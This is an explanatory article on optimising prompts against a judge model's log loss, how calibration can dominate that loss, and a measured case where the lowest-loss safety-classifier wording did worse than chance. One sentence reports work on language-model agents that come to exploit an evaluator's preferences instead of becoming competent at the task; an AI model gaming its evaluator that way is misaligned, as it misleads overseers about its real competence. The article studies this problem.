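# How optimising a prompt against one judge model's loss can exploit the judge's calibration

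## How a prompt is optimised against a judge's loss

A large language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece, and its predictions depend on the prompt, the instruction that comes before the question. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead the model to answer quite different numbers of questions correctly. Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for the wording that scores best on a set of example questions with known good answers. Usually a language model proposes new wordings and a scoring rule is used to choose among them.

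The most direct rule is to choose the prompt that produces the most correct answers. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that uses this rule. The program runs the current prompt on a training set and collects the questions the model got wrong. A proposal model reads the prompt and those failures and writes revised versions. The program then selects the version with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

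Counting correct answers is slow because the model must write out an answer to every question under every candidate prompt. It is also coarse, since accuracy on 50 questions moves in steps of two percentage points, which leaves many candidates tied.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) ranked prompts either by accuracy or by a finer score, the log probability that the model gave to the known good answer. They expected log probability to help most among poor prompts, which accuracy barely distinguishes. But when they tested their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, with 250 candidate instructions on each of 24 tasks, accuracy correlated better with test performance, so they made it the default. The comparison somewhat favours accuracy, since test performance was itself measured as accuracy. Scoring by probability later came back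 into use, mainly because it takes so little compute.

### Likelihood judges and the loss

A likelihood judge is a language model that scores a prompt without writing anything. The program feeds it the prompt, a question and the reference answer, meaning the known good answer, and reads off the probability that the judge gives to that answer. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is therefore a product with one factor per token, and each factor takes the earlier tokens into account. For a prompt $P$, a question $x$, a judge $M$ and a reference answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

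$$\ell_M(P; x, y) = -\log p_M(y \mid P, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_M(y_t \mid P, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the prompt's score is the average of this over all the examples. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A judge that is certain of the reference answer has a loss of zero, and the loss grows as the probability shrinks. Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood (NLL).

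Suppose the reference answer is "forty-two", which splits into the tokens "forty", "-" and "two". Under prompt A, the judge gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The whole answer then has probability 0.432, and the loss is 0.511 + 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.839 nats. Under prompt B, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, and the loss is three quarters lower, at 0.208 nats, so the optimiser selects prompt B. Yet if the judge always wrote its most probable token, it would write "forty-two" under both prompts, because all six probabilities are above one half.

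Some authors divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses this average, called log-perplexity, which is 0.280 for prompt A. The choice matters when answers differ in length, because a long answer usually weighs more than a short one under the plain sum.

A grading judge reads an answer that a model has written and returns a mark or a verdict. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used one Llama 3.3 model in this role, both to guide the search and to score the resulting prompts. To address this circularity, the paper also had judges from other model families re-score the same outputs, and its method kept its lead over a rival. Unlike a grading judge, a likelihood judge scores only the reference answer, so its score doesn't depend directly on what a model would write under the new prompt.

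### PMPO, step by step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, built a complete optimiser around the loss. The name stands for Probabilistic Metric Prompt Optimization. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model divides the current prompt into at most five self-contained units, such as a rule or an example. The program masks one unit at a time and recomputes the average loss. For unit $j$ it records $\Delta\mathcal{L}_j = \mathcal{L}(P^{-j}) - \mathcal{L}(P)$, where $P^{-j}$ is the prompt with that unit masked. A positive value means that the unit was keeping the loss down; a negative value means that the prompt scores better without it.
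2. The program picks the three training examples with the highest loss under the current prompt.
3. For each of these, a model receives the task description, the current prompt, the example with its reference answer, the results of the masking and some editing instructions. It writes four new prompts.
4. The judge scores all twelve rewrites and the current prompt. The one with the lowest loss goes into the next round, so if no rewrite does better, the current prompt stays.

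The loop runs for up to 20 rounds on at most 50 training examples. Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive $\Delta\mathcal{L}_j$ as a contribution to task performance, meaning the quality of the model's answers. Strictly, it is a contribution to a low loss, which is the same thing only as long as a lower loss means better answers. They also mention accuracy as a possible criterion for step 4, though their algorithm compares losses.

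Some data comes as pairs, with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For these PMPO uses a pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p_M(y^+ \mid x, P) - \log p_M(y^- \mid x, P)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The experiments set $\beta = 1$, which reduces the loss to $-\log\frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss therefore depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the preferred answer has probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is 0.405. If a new prompt changes these to 0.002 and 0.0005, the loss falls to 0.223, even though the preferred answer is now ten times less probable. On multiple-choice tasks, PMPO treats the correct option as preferred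 and the wrong options as rejected.

Optimising against a loss is fast because a model can score a reference answer in one forward pass, whereas writing an answer takes one pass for every token. The reference answer's tokens already exist, so the network can process them in parallel. According to the published abstract by Zhao and colleagues, PMPO generates text only to propose rewrites. A full run took them about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The method also works with small models that can't write useful criticism of a prompt but can still output probabilities. The score is continuous, so a rewrite that makes the reference answers slightly more probable scores slightly better, even though the number of correct answers might not change.

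Prompts with a low loss are often good prompts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, Zhao and colleagues report that the model Qwen2.5-14B averaged 80.6% accuracy with PMPO's prompts, against 78.0% with the best rival optimiser's and 75.2% with the starting prompt, "Let's think step by step". Compared with the starting prompt, accuracy rose on 20 of the tasks and fell on the other three. The largest drop was from 77.6% to 73.6%, on a task about ambiguous pronouns. That is ten questions out of 250, which chance or overfitting to a few training examples could explain. Still, PMPO replaces a prompt only when the training loss falls, and on this task the lower loss did not bring better answers.

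The paper publishes one loss curve, for AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with worked solutions. Over 19 rounds the loss fell from 1.974 to 1.796. These are probably per-token averages, since a worked solution of several sentences could hardly have a total loss of two nats. If so, the typical probability of a token rose from about 14% to about 17%. The paper gives no accuracies for the curve, but it separately reports AQUA-RAT accuracies of 84.3% for the starting prompt and 84.6% for PMPO, a difference of one question on a test set of 254. The prompt at the end of the curve also oddly describes the task as one about geometric shapes, such as finding a curved surface area, although the data set covers algebra problems in general.

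### What the search can exploit

In *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include four of PMPO's five authors, later called this weakness evaluator overfitting. They write that a prompt may lower a single judge's loss by exploiting that judge's "calibration or stylistic preferences" yet fail to carry over to other models. Their method, GMPO, averages the losses of several judges.

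Calibration is the match between stated probability and actual frequency. On days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains 80% of the time. A language model that assigns its answers a 95% probability on average but gets only 70% of them right is overconfident. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured the calibration of seven models that classify content as safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction on two benchmarks. For the wording with the median loss, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. They stress that calibration is separate from ranking, since a model can reliably score unsafe items above safe ones and still assign the wrong probabilities to both.

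A prompt's wording affects the judge's confidence, so a search over wordings can find one that lowers the loss without adding any correct answers, as prompt B did above. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) corrected the model's probabilities for miscalibration and found that the corrected values picked better prompts. This suggests that the raw probabilities had not fully ranked the prompts by quality.

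A prompt can also lower the loss by leading the judge to expect the reference answer's style, even if the judge is no surer of the content. The loss covers every token of the answer, so it depends on length, layout and phrasing as well as content.

Both are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that when people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, they will close calls without solving the callers' problems. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026) applies the law to language-model agents that come to exploit an evaluator's preferences instead of becoming competent at the task. Prompt optimisation can have the same effect without such an agent or any intent to cheat, because a full PMPO run compares up to 240 rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest loss, whatever the reason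 for that low loss.

### From the judge's loss to the target's answers

The model that will eventually use the optimised prompt is called the target model. A lower loss on the judge may not lead to better answers from the target, for two different reasons.

The judge's loss can fall while the answers that the same model would write stay the same or get worse. Veličković and colleagues attribute this to perplexity mixing confidence with correctness, so that a less accurate model with better-calibrated confidence can have lower perplexity. The gap can also arise when a question has several correct answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question to which "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct. If the reference answer is one of them, any probability that the judge gives to the other raises the loss. Another of the paper's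 questions has seven correct answers. A model that spread its probability evenly over all seven would always be right, but its loss on any one of them would still be $\log 7$, about 1.95 nats. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) reports a related mismatch on multiple-choice benchmarks, where the option with the highest probability is often not the answer that the model gives when it writes freely.

The gap between judge and target arises when a model other than the judge uses the prompt. Developers often use a separate judge because most commercial providers report probabilities only for tokens their own model has generated, so an outsider cannot score a reference answer in one pass. In the PMPO paper, Zhao and colleagues advise against scoring the answer token by token, because of the cost, and instead optimise on an open model and transfer the prompt. On a navigation task, prompts from the open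 Qwen2.5-32B improved the performance of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Transfer between open models was less consistent. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 58.0% with its own prompt and 46.4% with one from Llama-3.1-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.0% with its own prompt and 86.0% with the one from Qwen2.5-32B.

Wider tests of prompt transfer are just as mixed. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving optimised prompts between models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one text follows from another. On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that the effect depended on the pair of models, though one model's prompt improved all seven others, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. Neither result shows that calibration in particular fails to carry over. Models also differ in what they know and in how well they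 follow long instructions, and either difference could make a prompt work less well on a new model.

When the judge and target are the same model, the only gap is between the loss and the answers. In PMPO's main experiments, Qwen2.5-14B rewrote the prompts, scored them and answered the test questions, so poor transfer cannot explain why results on three tasks got worse. When the judge and target are different models, a disappointing result on the target could come from the gap between loss and answers or from poor transfer. To find out which, someone has to mark the judge's own answers under the new prompt as well.

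## How the loss can fall through changed confidence alone

A judge's loss is the sum of two terms, one measuring how far its stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies and the other measuring how poorly its predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. If a new prompt lowers the first term by more than it raises the second, the total falls. The optimiser compares only totals, so it can select a prompt under which the judge makes more mistakes.

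The split comes from the scoring of weather forecasts. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Sanders, who divided the Brier score this way in 1963. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. DeGroot and Fienberg later showed that the same division works for every proper score, which includes log loss. A score is proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the true probabilities. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result from two outcomes to any finite number.

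### Calibration loss and refinement loss

Suppose the judge chooses among a fixed set of answers, and sort the questions into groups that received the same prediction $p$, the list of probabilities for the possible answers. Let $C$ be the actual frequencies of the correct answers within a group. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 90% on a hundred questions, and "yes" is correct for 75 of them, then $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $C = (0.75, 0.25)$. The average loss in a group is $-\sum_k C_k \log p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k C_k \log C_k$ gives

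$$-\sum_k C_k \log p_k \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_k C_k \log \frac{C_k}{p_k}}_{\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_k C_k \log C_k\Big)}_{H(C)}$$

and averaging over all the groups gives the split for the whole set of questions:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the calibration loss. It is the extra loss from reporting $p$ when the true frequencies are $C$, and it is zero only when the two match. The second term, the entropy $H(C)$, is the refinement loss. It is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true frequencies in each group. It is zero if every question in a group has the same correct answer, and for yes/no questions it is largest, at 0.693 nats, if the group is split evenly. For the hundred questions above, the loss of 0.65 nats is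 the sum of 0.09 calibration loss and 0.56 refinement loss.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement loss equals the lowest loss achievable by applying a function to the judge's predictions, without looking at the questions again. The best such function replaces each $p$ with the matching $C$, and the calibration loss is the amount by which this reduces the loss.

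Temperature scaling is a simple function of this kind. For yes/no questions it converts the probability to log-odds, divides by a number $T$ called the temperature, and converts back:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{-1}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The function is strictly increasing, so two questions have the same prediction afterwards if and only if they had the same one before. Each group therefore contains the same questions and has the same $C$, so the refinement loss is unchanged and only $p$ moves. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that any gain in log loss from temperature scaling on the whole population must then come from calibration. The judge's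 answers don't change either, because a probability of 50% stays at 50% and no other probability crosses it.

Recalibration means fitting such a function on labelled examples. Silva Filho and colleagues describe several alternatives to temperature scaling. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with a slope and an offset. It was designed for unbounded scores and can make an overconfident model's calibration worse when applied directly to its probabilities, so people usually convert those to log-odds first. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing step function, so it can correct odder patterns of miscalibration. However, it gives neighbouring predictions the same value, which can raise the refinement loss, and it sometimes outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, where a single error makes the log loss infinite. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) measures miscalibration as the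 average score before recalibration minus the average score after it, and shows that the resulting split is exact. Flexible functions overfit when there are few examples, so temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, is the safer choice for the 50 or so that a prompt optimiser typically uses.

A new prompt can do more than a remapping, because it can also regroup the questions. Its effect on the loss is

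$$\Delta\,\text{loss} = \Delta\,\text{calibration loss} + \Delta\,\text{refinement loss}$$

and the two changes can have opposite signs.

Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording changes a model's confidence more readily than it changes the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five ways of asking language models whether one variable causes another. On three data sets, asking for step-by-step reasoning brought one Gemma model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. It did not consistently raise the model's AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing).

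Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept even the answer fixed. They showed six models a multiple-choice question with an answer, changing only the answer's position in the conversation so that it appeared to be either the model's own or the user's. They then read off the probability that the model gave to the answer being true. It was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

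### Two prompts for the same questions

A small example shows how the two changes can add up to the wrong choice. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and that it errs equally often on both kinds. Under prompt A it is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Under prompt B it is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer 70%. The losses are

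$$\text{A: } -0.8\log 0.99 - 0.2\log 0.01 = 0.929 \qquad \text{B: } -0.7\log 0.7 - 0.3\log 0.3 = 0.611$$

so the optimiser selects B.

| | Right answers | Confidence | Loss | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80% | 99% | 0.929 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| Prompt B | 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Prompt A, recalibrated | 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Constant guess | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

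Moving from A to B lowers calibration loss by 0.429 nats and raises refinement loss by 0.111 nats. The total loss falls by a third, even though the share of wrong answers rises by half. Temperature scaling with $T \approx 3.3$ lowers A's confidence from 99% to 80%, which gives A the lowest loss of all.

In this example B contains strictly less information than A. Someone who had only A's answers could produce a forecast statistically indistinguishable from B by reversing one answer in six at random and reporting 70% every time. Bröcker calls a forecast "sufficient" for another if it can be used to imitate the other in this way. The sufficient forecast never has the worse expected score when both are calibrated, but Bröcker concludes that neither is guaranteed to score better unless both are calibrated, since poor calibration can outweigh better information.

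The last row of the table shows a judge that ignores the question and always gives 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, because half the answers are "yes", and its loss is lower than prompt A's. In the image-safety tests by Weng and colleagues, the wording with the median loss also did worse than a constant 50% guess, for all seven models on both benchmarks.

People who train neural networks face the same problem when they keep the saved version with the lowest loss on validation data, as they usually do. When Berta and colleagues tracked both terms for an image classifier, the two reached their minima at different points in training, and the version with the lowest total loss minimised neither term. They recommend choosing by the loss after temperature scaling. In their experiments on image data, this gave a lower final loss than choosing by raw loss and scaling afterwards, but the benefit was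 less clear on small data sets. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) had already found that temperature scaling, along with two ways of combining models, can reverse which of two models looks better. Neither paper studied prompts, but an optimiser that keeps the candidate with the lowest loss makes the same kind of choice.

### Why overconfident judges are the most exposed

Under prompt A, a right answer has a loss of 0.01 nats and a wrong one has a loss of 4.6. Only a fifth of the answers are wrong, but they account for 99% of the total loss. Silva Filho and colleagues note that, generally, a few cases in which the true answer got a very low probability can dominate the average log loss.

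The judge can reduce the loss from those errors by making fewer of them or by being less confident in all its answers. Starting from prompt A, one more percentage point of accuracy lowers the loss by 0.046 nats. Lowering the confidence from 99% to 98% lowers it by 0.131, nearly three times as much. To match B's loss while staying 99% confident, the judge would need to be right 87% of the time, and it would need 85% to match the constant guess. So a rewrite that only makes the judge more cautious, perhaps by warning that many of the questions are tricky, could easily lower the loss more than one that helps it answer more of them correctly.

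When a judge is nearly calibrated, improving its accuracy lowers the loss more than adjusting its confidence does. If it is right 80% of the time and 85% confident, one more percentage point of accuracy lowers the loss by 0.017 nats, while one point less confidence lowers it by only 0.003. At exact calibration, raising or lowering confidence across all answers increases the loss.

Many current judges are probably closer to prompt A. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tends to make models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the tuned and untuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. It also raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar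 confidence, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points.

The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B. Its accuracy rose from 49% untuned to 58% after tuning and in chat format, but its Brier score, where lower is better, more than doubled from 0.197 to 0.416. Choosing between the two versions by Brier score would therefore have favoured the less accurate one. The tuned version's calibration error was 0.42, about the same as that of a model that is certain of every answer and wrong 42% of the time.

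The Brier score is less sensitive than log loss to confident errors, because the penalty for a single error is at most 1. In the two-prompt example, it ranks A ahead of B, with scores of 0.196 and 0.210. The difference in sensitivity is only one of degree, as the Gemma result shows. All proper scores penalise miscalibration, and with enough of it any of them can rank the less accurate option higher.

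Developers can seldom look up calibration figures that would show how exposed their judge is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. All the reports included capability benchmark results, but none included a measure of calibration.

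### When better calibration is a real improvement

Under B, outcomes given a probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time. This could make B the better prompt, depending on how the probabilities are used afterwards.

A filter with a fixed threshold relies directly on the model's probabilities. Suppose a program builds a training set and keeps only the answers to which the model gives at least 90%. Under prompt A every answer passes, and a fifth of them are wrong. Under prompt B none passes, which is correct because the answers are never 90% reliable. Silva Filho and colleagues give a general rule for decisions in which one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a false "yes" does four times as much damage as a false "no", the program should answer "yes" only at 80% or above. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that software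 agents may use a confidence value to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. A drop in calibration loss is an improvement for all these uses.

The gain is limited, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model which is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell which of its answers are right. Prompt B produces exactly this pattern. A program that keeps only the most reliable half of the answers needs a good ranking, which calibration does not provide.

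Calibrated probabilities don't require giving up accuracy. Recalibrating prompt A removes the same overconfidence and keeps the extra ten points of accuracy, and the optimiser already has the reference answers needed for the fitting. Recalibration is possible even when a provider hides the probabilities. Plaud and colleagues fit a temperature for yes/no questions from a single bit per question, which they get by adding a chosen constant to the score of one answer and observing which answer the model then gives.

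The gain is also limited to the model and the kind of confidence that the loss measured. If a different model will use the prompt, improving the judge's calibration doesn't help that model's users. Even with a single model, the loss is computed from token probabilities, whereas users mostly see confidence expressed in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other.

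Many applications use only the model's top answer, so they gain nothing when the judge gives the same answers with less confidence. If the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, as chat systems often do, lower confidence even does harm. Prompt A would then produce the right answer 79% of the time and prompt B only 58%, because under prompt B the model would often give the answer to which it assigns a lower probability.

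### When a change in calibration also changes the answers

Calibration loss can come from a bias toward one answer as well as from overconfidence, and removing the bias can improve the answers. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 80% whenever "yes" is correct and 60% whenever "no" is correct. It answers "yes" every time and is right on half the questions. Its probabilities separate the two kinds of question perfectly, so its refinement loss is zero and the whole loss of 0.57 nats is calibration loss. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds, so that 70% becomes 50%, makes every answer right. Platt scaling can do this, but temperature scaling can't because it leaves 50% unchanged.

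This kind of bias explains an older finding that seems to contradict the two-prompt example. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) reported that "calibrated" prompts were also more accurate. They generated many ten-token prompts for GPT-2 large, gave the model an input with no evidence for any label, such as "This is a movie review", and measured how evenly it divided its probability among the possible labels. Accuracy tended to be higher when the division was more even, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 on two sets of reviews and 0.43 on news topics. Some of the best prompts for judging reviews contained words like "disappointing", which may have offset the model's bias towards "positive".

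However, Shi and colleagues measured balance between the labels, not whether answers given 80% probability were correct 80% of the time. A model can be perfectly balanced on an empty input and still be badly overconfident on real ones. Their result suggests that removing a bias towards one label was useful for a small model from 2019, but it provides little evidence about changes in overall confidence.

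Correcting for this bias did not reliably improve prompt selection either. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* tested two standard corrections, which adjust each label's probability by the probability it receives on an empty or meaningless input. With 100 prompts for each of 13 data sets, both corrections made the selected prompts worse on average, whether applied to the choice of prompt, the model's answers or both. One correction lowered the performance of more than half the prompts on seven of the data sets.

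The correction that did pick better prompts was the paper's own, which uses a label's average probability over all the real inputs. It worked best when the researchers also applied it to the model's answers. When they applied it only to the choice of prompt, it consistently led to worse prompts. The study's selection methods used signs such as how varied and how confident the predictions were, not reference answers, so the results do not carry over directly to a search that minimises the loss. The corrections also had no reference answers to learn from, but recalibration does. On the examples used for fitting, the best temperature can never give a higher loss than leaving the probabilities unchanged.

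## A measured case: the lowest loss picked a prompt worse than chance

Weng and colleagues recorded a real case that is more extreme than the invented prompts A and B. Their seven models read both images and text. All 15 wordings of the safety instruction ask for the letter U (unsafe) or S (safe) as the reply's first token. Five wordings (A1 to A5) forbid anything after the letter, five (B1 to B5) allow a short explanation, and five (C1 to C5) allow an explanation in a looser or set format, such as in parentheses.

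To score an image, the program reads the raw scores $\ell_U$ and $\ell_S$ that the model gives to the two letters, ignores all other tokens, and computes

$$p_U = \frac{e^{\ell_U}}{e^{\ell_U} + e^{\ell_S}}$$

The loss is $-\log p_U$ if people labelled the image unsafe and $-\log(1 - p_U)$ if they labelled it safe. Each model is therefore a likelihood judge with a one-token reference answer. The same model is also the target, and its verdict is the more probable letter.

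The images come from *UnsafeBench*, for which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated pictures by hand, using 11 categories of unsafe content such as violence and hate. For each model, Weng and colleagues selected the wording with the lowest average loss on 8,109 of these images, 40% of them unsafe. They tested it on the remaining 2,037 images and then, without refitting anything, on a second benchmark called HoliSafe-Bench.

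### Why C3 had the lowest loss

Choosing the wording with the lowest loss selected C3 for two of the seven models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. C3's AUROC, here the chance that a random unsafe image scores above a random safe one, was below 0.5 on both. The other 14 wordings all had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.79 on these two models, and error rates between 26% and 38%.

The table compares C3 with the wording that had the second-lowest loss on each model. All figures are for the training images. The fifth and last rows can be calculated from the other rows.

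| | Qwen, C3 | Qwen, B1 | Gemma, C3 | Gemma, B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.265 | 1.375 | 1.758 | 1.901 |
| AUROC | 0.432 | 0.779 | 0.366 | 0.772 |
| Wrong answers | 58.7% | 27.7% | 51.5% | 28.8% |
| Share of wrong answers with over 90% confidence | 28.9% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 87.3% |
| Confident wrong answers, as a share of all images | 17.0% | 18.4% | 29.4% | 25.1% |
| Loss from right answers | 0.123 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.017 |
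| Loss from wrong answers | 1.142 | 1.331 | 1.672 | 1.884 |
| Average loss per wrong answer | 1.95 | 4.81 | 3.25 | 6.54 |

Under C3, Qwen was wrong more than twice as often as under B1, and more often than a program that called every image safe, which would have been wrong 40% of the time. But its wrong answers had an average loss of 1.95 nats under C3, compared with 4.81 under B1, so they added less to the total loss even though there were more of them. Moving from B1 to C3 lowered the loss from wrong answers by 0.189 nats and raised the loss from right answers by 0.080, because Qwen was also less sure of its right answers. Overall, the loss was 0.109 nats lower under C3.

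C3 also slightly reduced the number of confident errors on Qwen, but on Gemma they rose from 25.1% to 29.4% of all images. This happened because Gemma gave many more wrong answers, even though a smaller share of them were confident. The lower loss on Gemma must therefore have come from the errors being less extreme. An error counts as confident at anything over 90%, and the loss rises from 2.3 nats at 90% confidence to 9.2 nats at 99.99%.

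Gemma made more confident errors with C3 than with B4, but they were much less extreme. The published figures are enough to check this. A wrong answer with at most 90% confidence has a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 nats. Subtracting the least and the most that such answers could have contributed leaves an average of 4.0 to 5.2 nats per confident error with C3, and 7.2 to 7.4 with B4.

C3 was poorly calibrated in the everyday sense. Under C3, Qwen was 77% confident on average and right 41% of the time, a wider gap than under B1, where it was 93% confident and right 72% of the time. On the test images, C3 had the highest expected calibration error of the 15 wordings on both models. But C3 did better than B1 on calibration loss, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty. About 0.85 of B1's 1.375 nats were calibration loss, judging by how much recalibration later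 removed. C3's calibration loss was probably near 0.6, since its predictions were nearly uninformative, and such predictions have a refinement loss of about 0.67 when 40% of the images are unsafe. C3's calibration loss was thus roughly a quarter of a nat lower than B1's, while its refinement loss was higher by a little over half that amount.

Weng and colleagues found that, across all 15 wordings, loss was closely correlated with the share of errors made with over 90% confidence, with rank correlations of 0.92 on Qwen and 0.83 on Gemma. The correlations between loss and AUROC were 0.00 and −0.11, so for these two models the loss gave almost no information about which wordings separated unsafe images from safe ones.

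### What might have gone wrong under C3

An AUROC below 0.5 can mean that a model's output contains the right information with the labels reversed, for example because the two letters were mixed up. Reversed labels could account for part of the result. Swapping U and S in C3's output would raise the AUROC to 0.568 on Qwen and 0.634 on Gemma, still well below the worst of the other wordings. Gemma's error rate would fall only from 51.5% to 48.5%. So C3's output also lost most of the information present in the same models' output under the other wordings.

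The wording of C3 may be part of the reason. The UnsafeBench version begins "Binary safety decision required" and explains the letters and the optional parentheses, but never mentions the image. This could make it unclear what the model is supposed to judge, which would make its probabilities less extreme. The omission can't be the whole explanation, because the HoliSafe-Bench version mentions both the image and the request, and C3 still had an AUROC of only 0.499 on Qwen and 0.326 on Gemma there.

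A shortage of examples did not cause the failure. With 8,109 images, the average loss is quite precise, and C3's loss on the test images was almost the same as in training (1.267 on Qwen and 1.765 on Gemma). The AUROC was already below 0.5 on the images used for the selection, so computing it there would have revealed the problem.

### The cost in missed images

A content filter usually has a limit on how many safe images it can block. Weng and colleagues set the threshold for each prompt so that the model caught as many unsafe training images as possible while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. When they applied the thresholds to the test images, Qwen caught 3.5% of the unsafe images with C3, and Gemma caught 3.0%. Flagging 5% of the images at random would have caught about 5% of the unsafe ones.

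When the researchers instead selected the wording that caught the most unsafe images within the budget, they got C1 for Qwen and B1 for Gemma. Of the 777 unsafe test images, C1 caught 33.7% (about 262 instead of 27) and B1 caught 34.9% (about 271 instead of 23), both with false-alarm rates just over 5%. Both selections used the same images, labels and 15 wordings.

C3's loss was poor in absolute terms, which was already a warning. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.693 nats, about half of C3's loss on Qwen and well under half of its loss on Gemma. Always answering 40%, the share of unsafe images in the training set, lowers the loss on the test images to 0.666. Only two of the seven models beat that figure with the wording selected by loss. For Qwen and Gemma, a wording that made the model answer 50% every time would have had a lower loss than all 15 tested.

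### Choosing the prompt and the recalibration together

Recalibrating the model's probabilities won't fix the problem if C3 has already been selected. Temperature scaling leaves C3's ranking unchanged. Platt scaling with a negative slope would reverse the ranking, but Qwen's AUROC would still be only 0.568.

Weng and colleagues therefore selected the wording and the recalibration together. They paired each of the 15 wordings with no recalibration, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which made 60 candidates. They divided the training images into five parts, fitted each recalibration function on four parts and applied it to the fifth, rotating until every image had a prediction from a function fitted without that image. They chose the candidate with the lowest loss on these predictions and refitted its function on all the training images.

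This selected B1 with Platt scaling for Qwen and C2 with isotonic regression for Gemma. On Gemma, C2 had the highest AUROC of the 15 wordings (0.785) but ranked only eighth on raw loss (2.691). On Qwen, B1 tied for the highest AUROC and had the lowest error rate. Loss on the test images fell from 1.267 with C3 to 0.526 for Qwen, and from 1.765 with C3 to 0.521 for Gemma. At the 5% false-alarm target, Qwen now caught 31.7% of the unsafe images and Gemma 32.3%, nearly as many as with the wordings selected for that target.

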